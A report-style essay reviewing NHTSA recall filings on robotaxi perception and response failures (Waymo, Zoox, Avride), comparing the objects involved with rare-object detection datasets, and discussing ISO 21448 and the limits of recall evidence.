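When a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it reports the defect to NHTSA on a standard form. For an automated driving system, the remedy is usually a software update. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had already updated every affected car by the time it filed the 2024 and 2025 recalls described below. The number of vehicles in a recall includes every vehicle that ran the software, whether or not it hit anything.

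Waymo did not state the cause of the defect in the form's field for it in any of the five filings cited below, so the causes have to come from its descriptions of the defect and the events. Those descriptions are Waymo's own account, which NHTSA published but has not necessarily confirmed.

### A towed pickup and a utility pole

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

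In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, Waymo writes that its software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a towed pickup that stayed at an angle to the tow truck. Waymo (2024) states more firmly in its public account that this angle led to the wrong prediction. The cars had therefore detected the pickup but mispredicted its motion.

The utility pole is a different kind of failure. On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, such a collision could occur only under four conditions:

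- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep away.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. The car had detected the pole but given it a low score. Some estimate of this kind is necessary to keep a car from braking for harmless objects such as twigs. Waymo changed both the software and the map.

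### Gates and chains

The pole crash came eight days after NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) lists 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, including collisions with gates and chains. The agency added nine more incidents, including the pole crash, in a letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024). It wrote that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

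Waymo recalled its driving software in May 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. Waymo attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object or how it responded. It doesn't say how many belong to each group, so the number of missed detections is unknown.

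A detector could plausibly miss a chain. With a lidar like the one on the nuScenes cars, neighbouring beams would be about 22 centimetres apart at 10 metres, so a horizontal chain could hang between two of them. Waymo's cars have different sensors, including cameras, so this example shows why a chain is hard to detect but doesn't establish what happened.

Waymo writes that software released in November 2024 made such collisions much less likely, but gives no figure. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December 2024, while Waymo was still rolling out the update, and Waymo doesn't state which version that car had.

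NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, citing the pole and barrier recalls (The Star, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025). By then the agency had 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury (*Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*).

### Cases from 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo writes that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car's response was too weak, even though detection worked. The filing omits the outcome, but WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that a creek in San Antonio swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later.

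Waymo's cars also drove into closed sections of freeway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars passed ramp closure signs without recognising them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo writes that in the Bay Area events the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so it is unclear whether perception failed. The filing mentions no collisions.

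Waymo updated the software in June, but the problem returned. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on two further filings in November 2026, eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more did so on 9 November. Cones marked some of these lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and that the company stopped freeway driving throughout the US. Neither report mentions a collision in a closed lane.

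The other November filing concerns a car that had stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on without a signal from the officer and hit another vehicle.

Zoox, a robotaxi company, recalled 105 vehicles in July 2026 because the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", especially near emergency scenes (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026). This is the clearest statement of a detection failure among the filings in this section, but smoke is not an object that a detector could enclose in a bounding box in the usual way.

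In May, NHTSA also opened an investigation into Avride, whose cars had been in 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin with an operator in the driver's seat. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), videos show some of the cars striking stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The agency doesn't name the objects or say whether the cars had detected them. These crashes may turn out to be the closest match to what corner-case datasets test.

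### Are these objects in the datasets?

The table compares the objects that deployed vehicles failed to detect with the rare objects in three datasets. CODA has a fixed class list. STU and DriveOSS each put all unknown objects into one outlier class, so their columns are based on examples the builders describe and are less certain.

| Object | Failure on record | CODA | STU | DriveOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
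| Pickup towed at an angle | Motion mispredicted | Similar (trailer) | Absent | Absent |
| Wooden utility pole | Judged harmless | Similar (bollard) | Absent | Absent |
| Gate | Detection or response, not separated | Similar (barrier) | Absent | Absent |
| Chain across the road | Detection or response, not separated | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Cones closing a lane | Recognition or priorities, not separated | Present | Absent | Absent |
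| Flood water | Detected, response too weak | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Heavy smoke | Not detected | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Fallen furniture (human drivers) | – | Similar (debris) | Similar (chair) | Similar (office chair) |

The objects in the staged datasets are much more like the debris that human drivers hit than the things that caused trouble for Waymo. CODA comes closer to the Waymo cases because it includes traffic facilities. The freeway events show that a familiar object can be part of a serious failure, although Nekrasov and colleagues consider CODA's cones and barriers too familiar to serve as anomalies.

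The datasets' methods help explain some of the gaps. COPG, the search pipeline behind the ONCE part of CODA, treats poles and fences as background. A utility pole fills most of its narrow box, so COPG would probably discard it. It might also discard a gate if the segmentation model labelled the gate as a fence. STU treats road infrastructure as ordinary. This is sensible for poles beside the road, but the pole in Phoenix was in the car's path.

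OpenAD, the benchmark with 3D boxes, includes tangled wires and cables near the ground, which are probably the closest match for a chain in any of the datasets. Any of the public benchmarks could be extended to include gates and chains without much difficulty. A team could hang a chain across a closed road as easily as it could put down a ladder, then measure how close a car gets before its model detects the chain.

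### Failures that a detection score would not reveal

None of these records attributes a collision with a solid object to a missed detection alone. Missed detections alone may have caused some of the gate and chain collisions and some of Avride's crashes. In the three collisions with a clear explanation (two with the pickup and one with the pole), the cars had detected the object.

On CODA, a box that fitted the towed pickup would count as a success, regardless of where the software predicted the pickup would go. A 3D benchmark would add the distance, the size and perhaps the heading. Even a correct heading might not have helped, because the pickup was moving backwards and at an angle. Software that predicts vehicles will travel roughly where they point could draw a perfect box and still get the path wrong. A test for this failure needs several seconds of recording and has to score the predicted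 path.

The pole would also count as detected on CODA or STU, because neither dataset tests whether a model can judge what a collision would do. It would be useful to label whether a car can safely drive over or through each object. A model that detected both a cardboard box and a concrete block could then lose points for treating them alike.

A detector could box every cone at a lane closure, and the car could still drive between two of them into the work area if the system didn't understand what the cones meant as a group. The failure with the officer at the junction is even harder to capture with single images, because the car recognised the signal but stopped obeying it once the officer was out of sight. Finding these failures requires running the whole driving system and checking what the vehicle does.

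Detection scores still matter, because a car can't assess the damage from hitting a pole it hasn't detected. Waymo's cars have several kinds of sensor and have had years of development, so systems with weaker perception may well fail earlier in the process. The recalls show that reliably detecting rare objects is only one requirement among several.

### Unknown hazardous scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though no component is broken, for example because a sensor or an algorithm has limits. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. The angled pickup was presumably an unknown hazardous scenario for Waymo before December 2023. Developers try to make the remaining risk from such scenarios acceptably small, partly by discovering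 them so that they can fix the problem and retest. A dataset of rare objects can help them do this. If a detector unexpectedly misses every low object in STU, for instance, its developers have found a weakness that probably extends to objects outside the dataset. But the dataset can't show how much remains undiscovered. If 3,000 randomly sampled encounters on the road produced no failure, a tester could be 95% confident that the failure rate for such encounters was below about 1 in 1,000. The same result on 3,000 objects chosen by researchers would give no such bound, because their choice doesn't reflect how often cars meet each kind of object.

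### Few cases and no denominator

Recalls provide limited evidence because nearly all of the detailed cases come from one company. The events are also not independent, since every car in a fleet runs much the same software. Two Waymo cars hit the same pickup within minutes, and seven drove into construction lanes on the same day. Counting these as nine separate failures would overstate the number of different weaknesses.

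The reporting rules also make crashes more likely to be recorded than other failures. In the first Waymo investigation, the company reported the crashes under a standing order, while NHTSA found the incidents without a crash in public sources. The agency's May 2024 letter links to videos and posts on social media, including one of a Waymo car repeatedly leaving its lane behind a towed tree. If a car brakes late for a ladder and narrowly misses it, the incident may never be recorded, especially if nobody films it.

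There is no public count of the rare objects that Waymo's cars detected and avoided. In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA asked Waymo for its mileage by month and area, which would give a rate of incidents per mile but wouldn't show how often the cars encountered a gate or a chain. Waymo told reporters in 2026 that it provides more than half a million trips a week, so its cars must pass a great many cones without trouble. Without the number of encounters, 16 collisions with gates and chains can't be converted into a miss rate or compared with a detector's recall on CODA.
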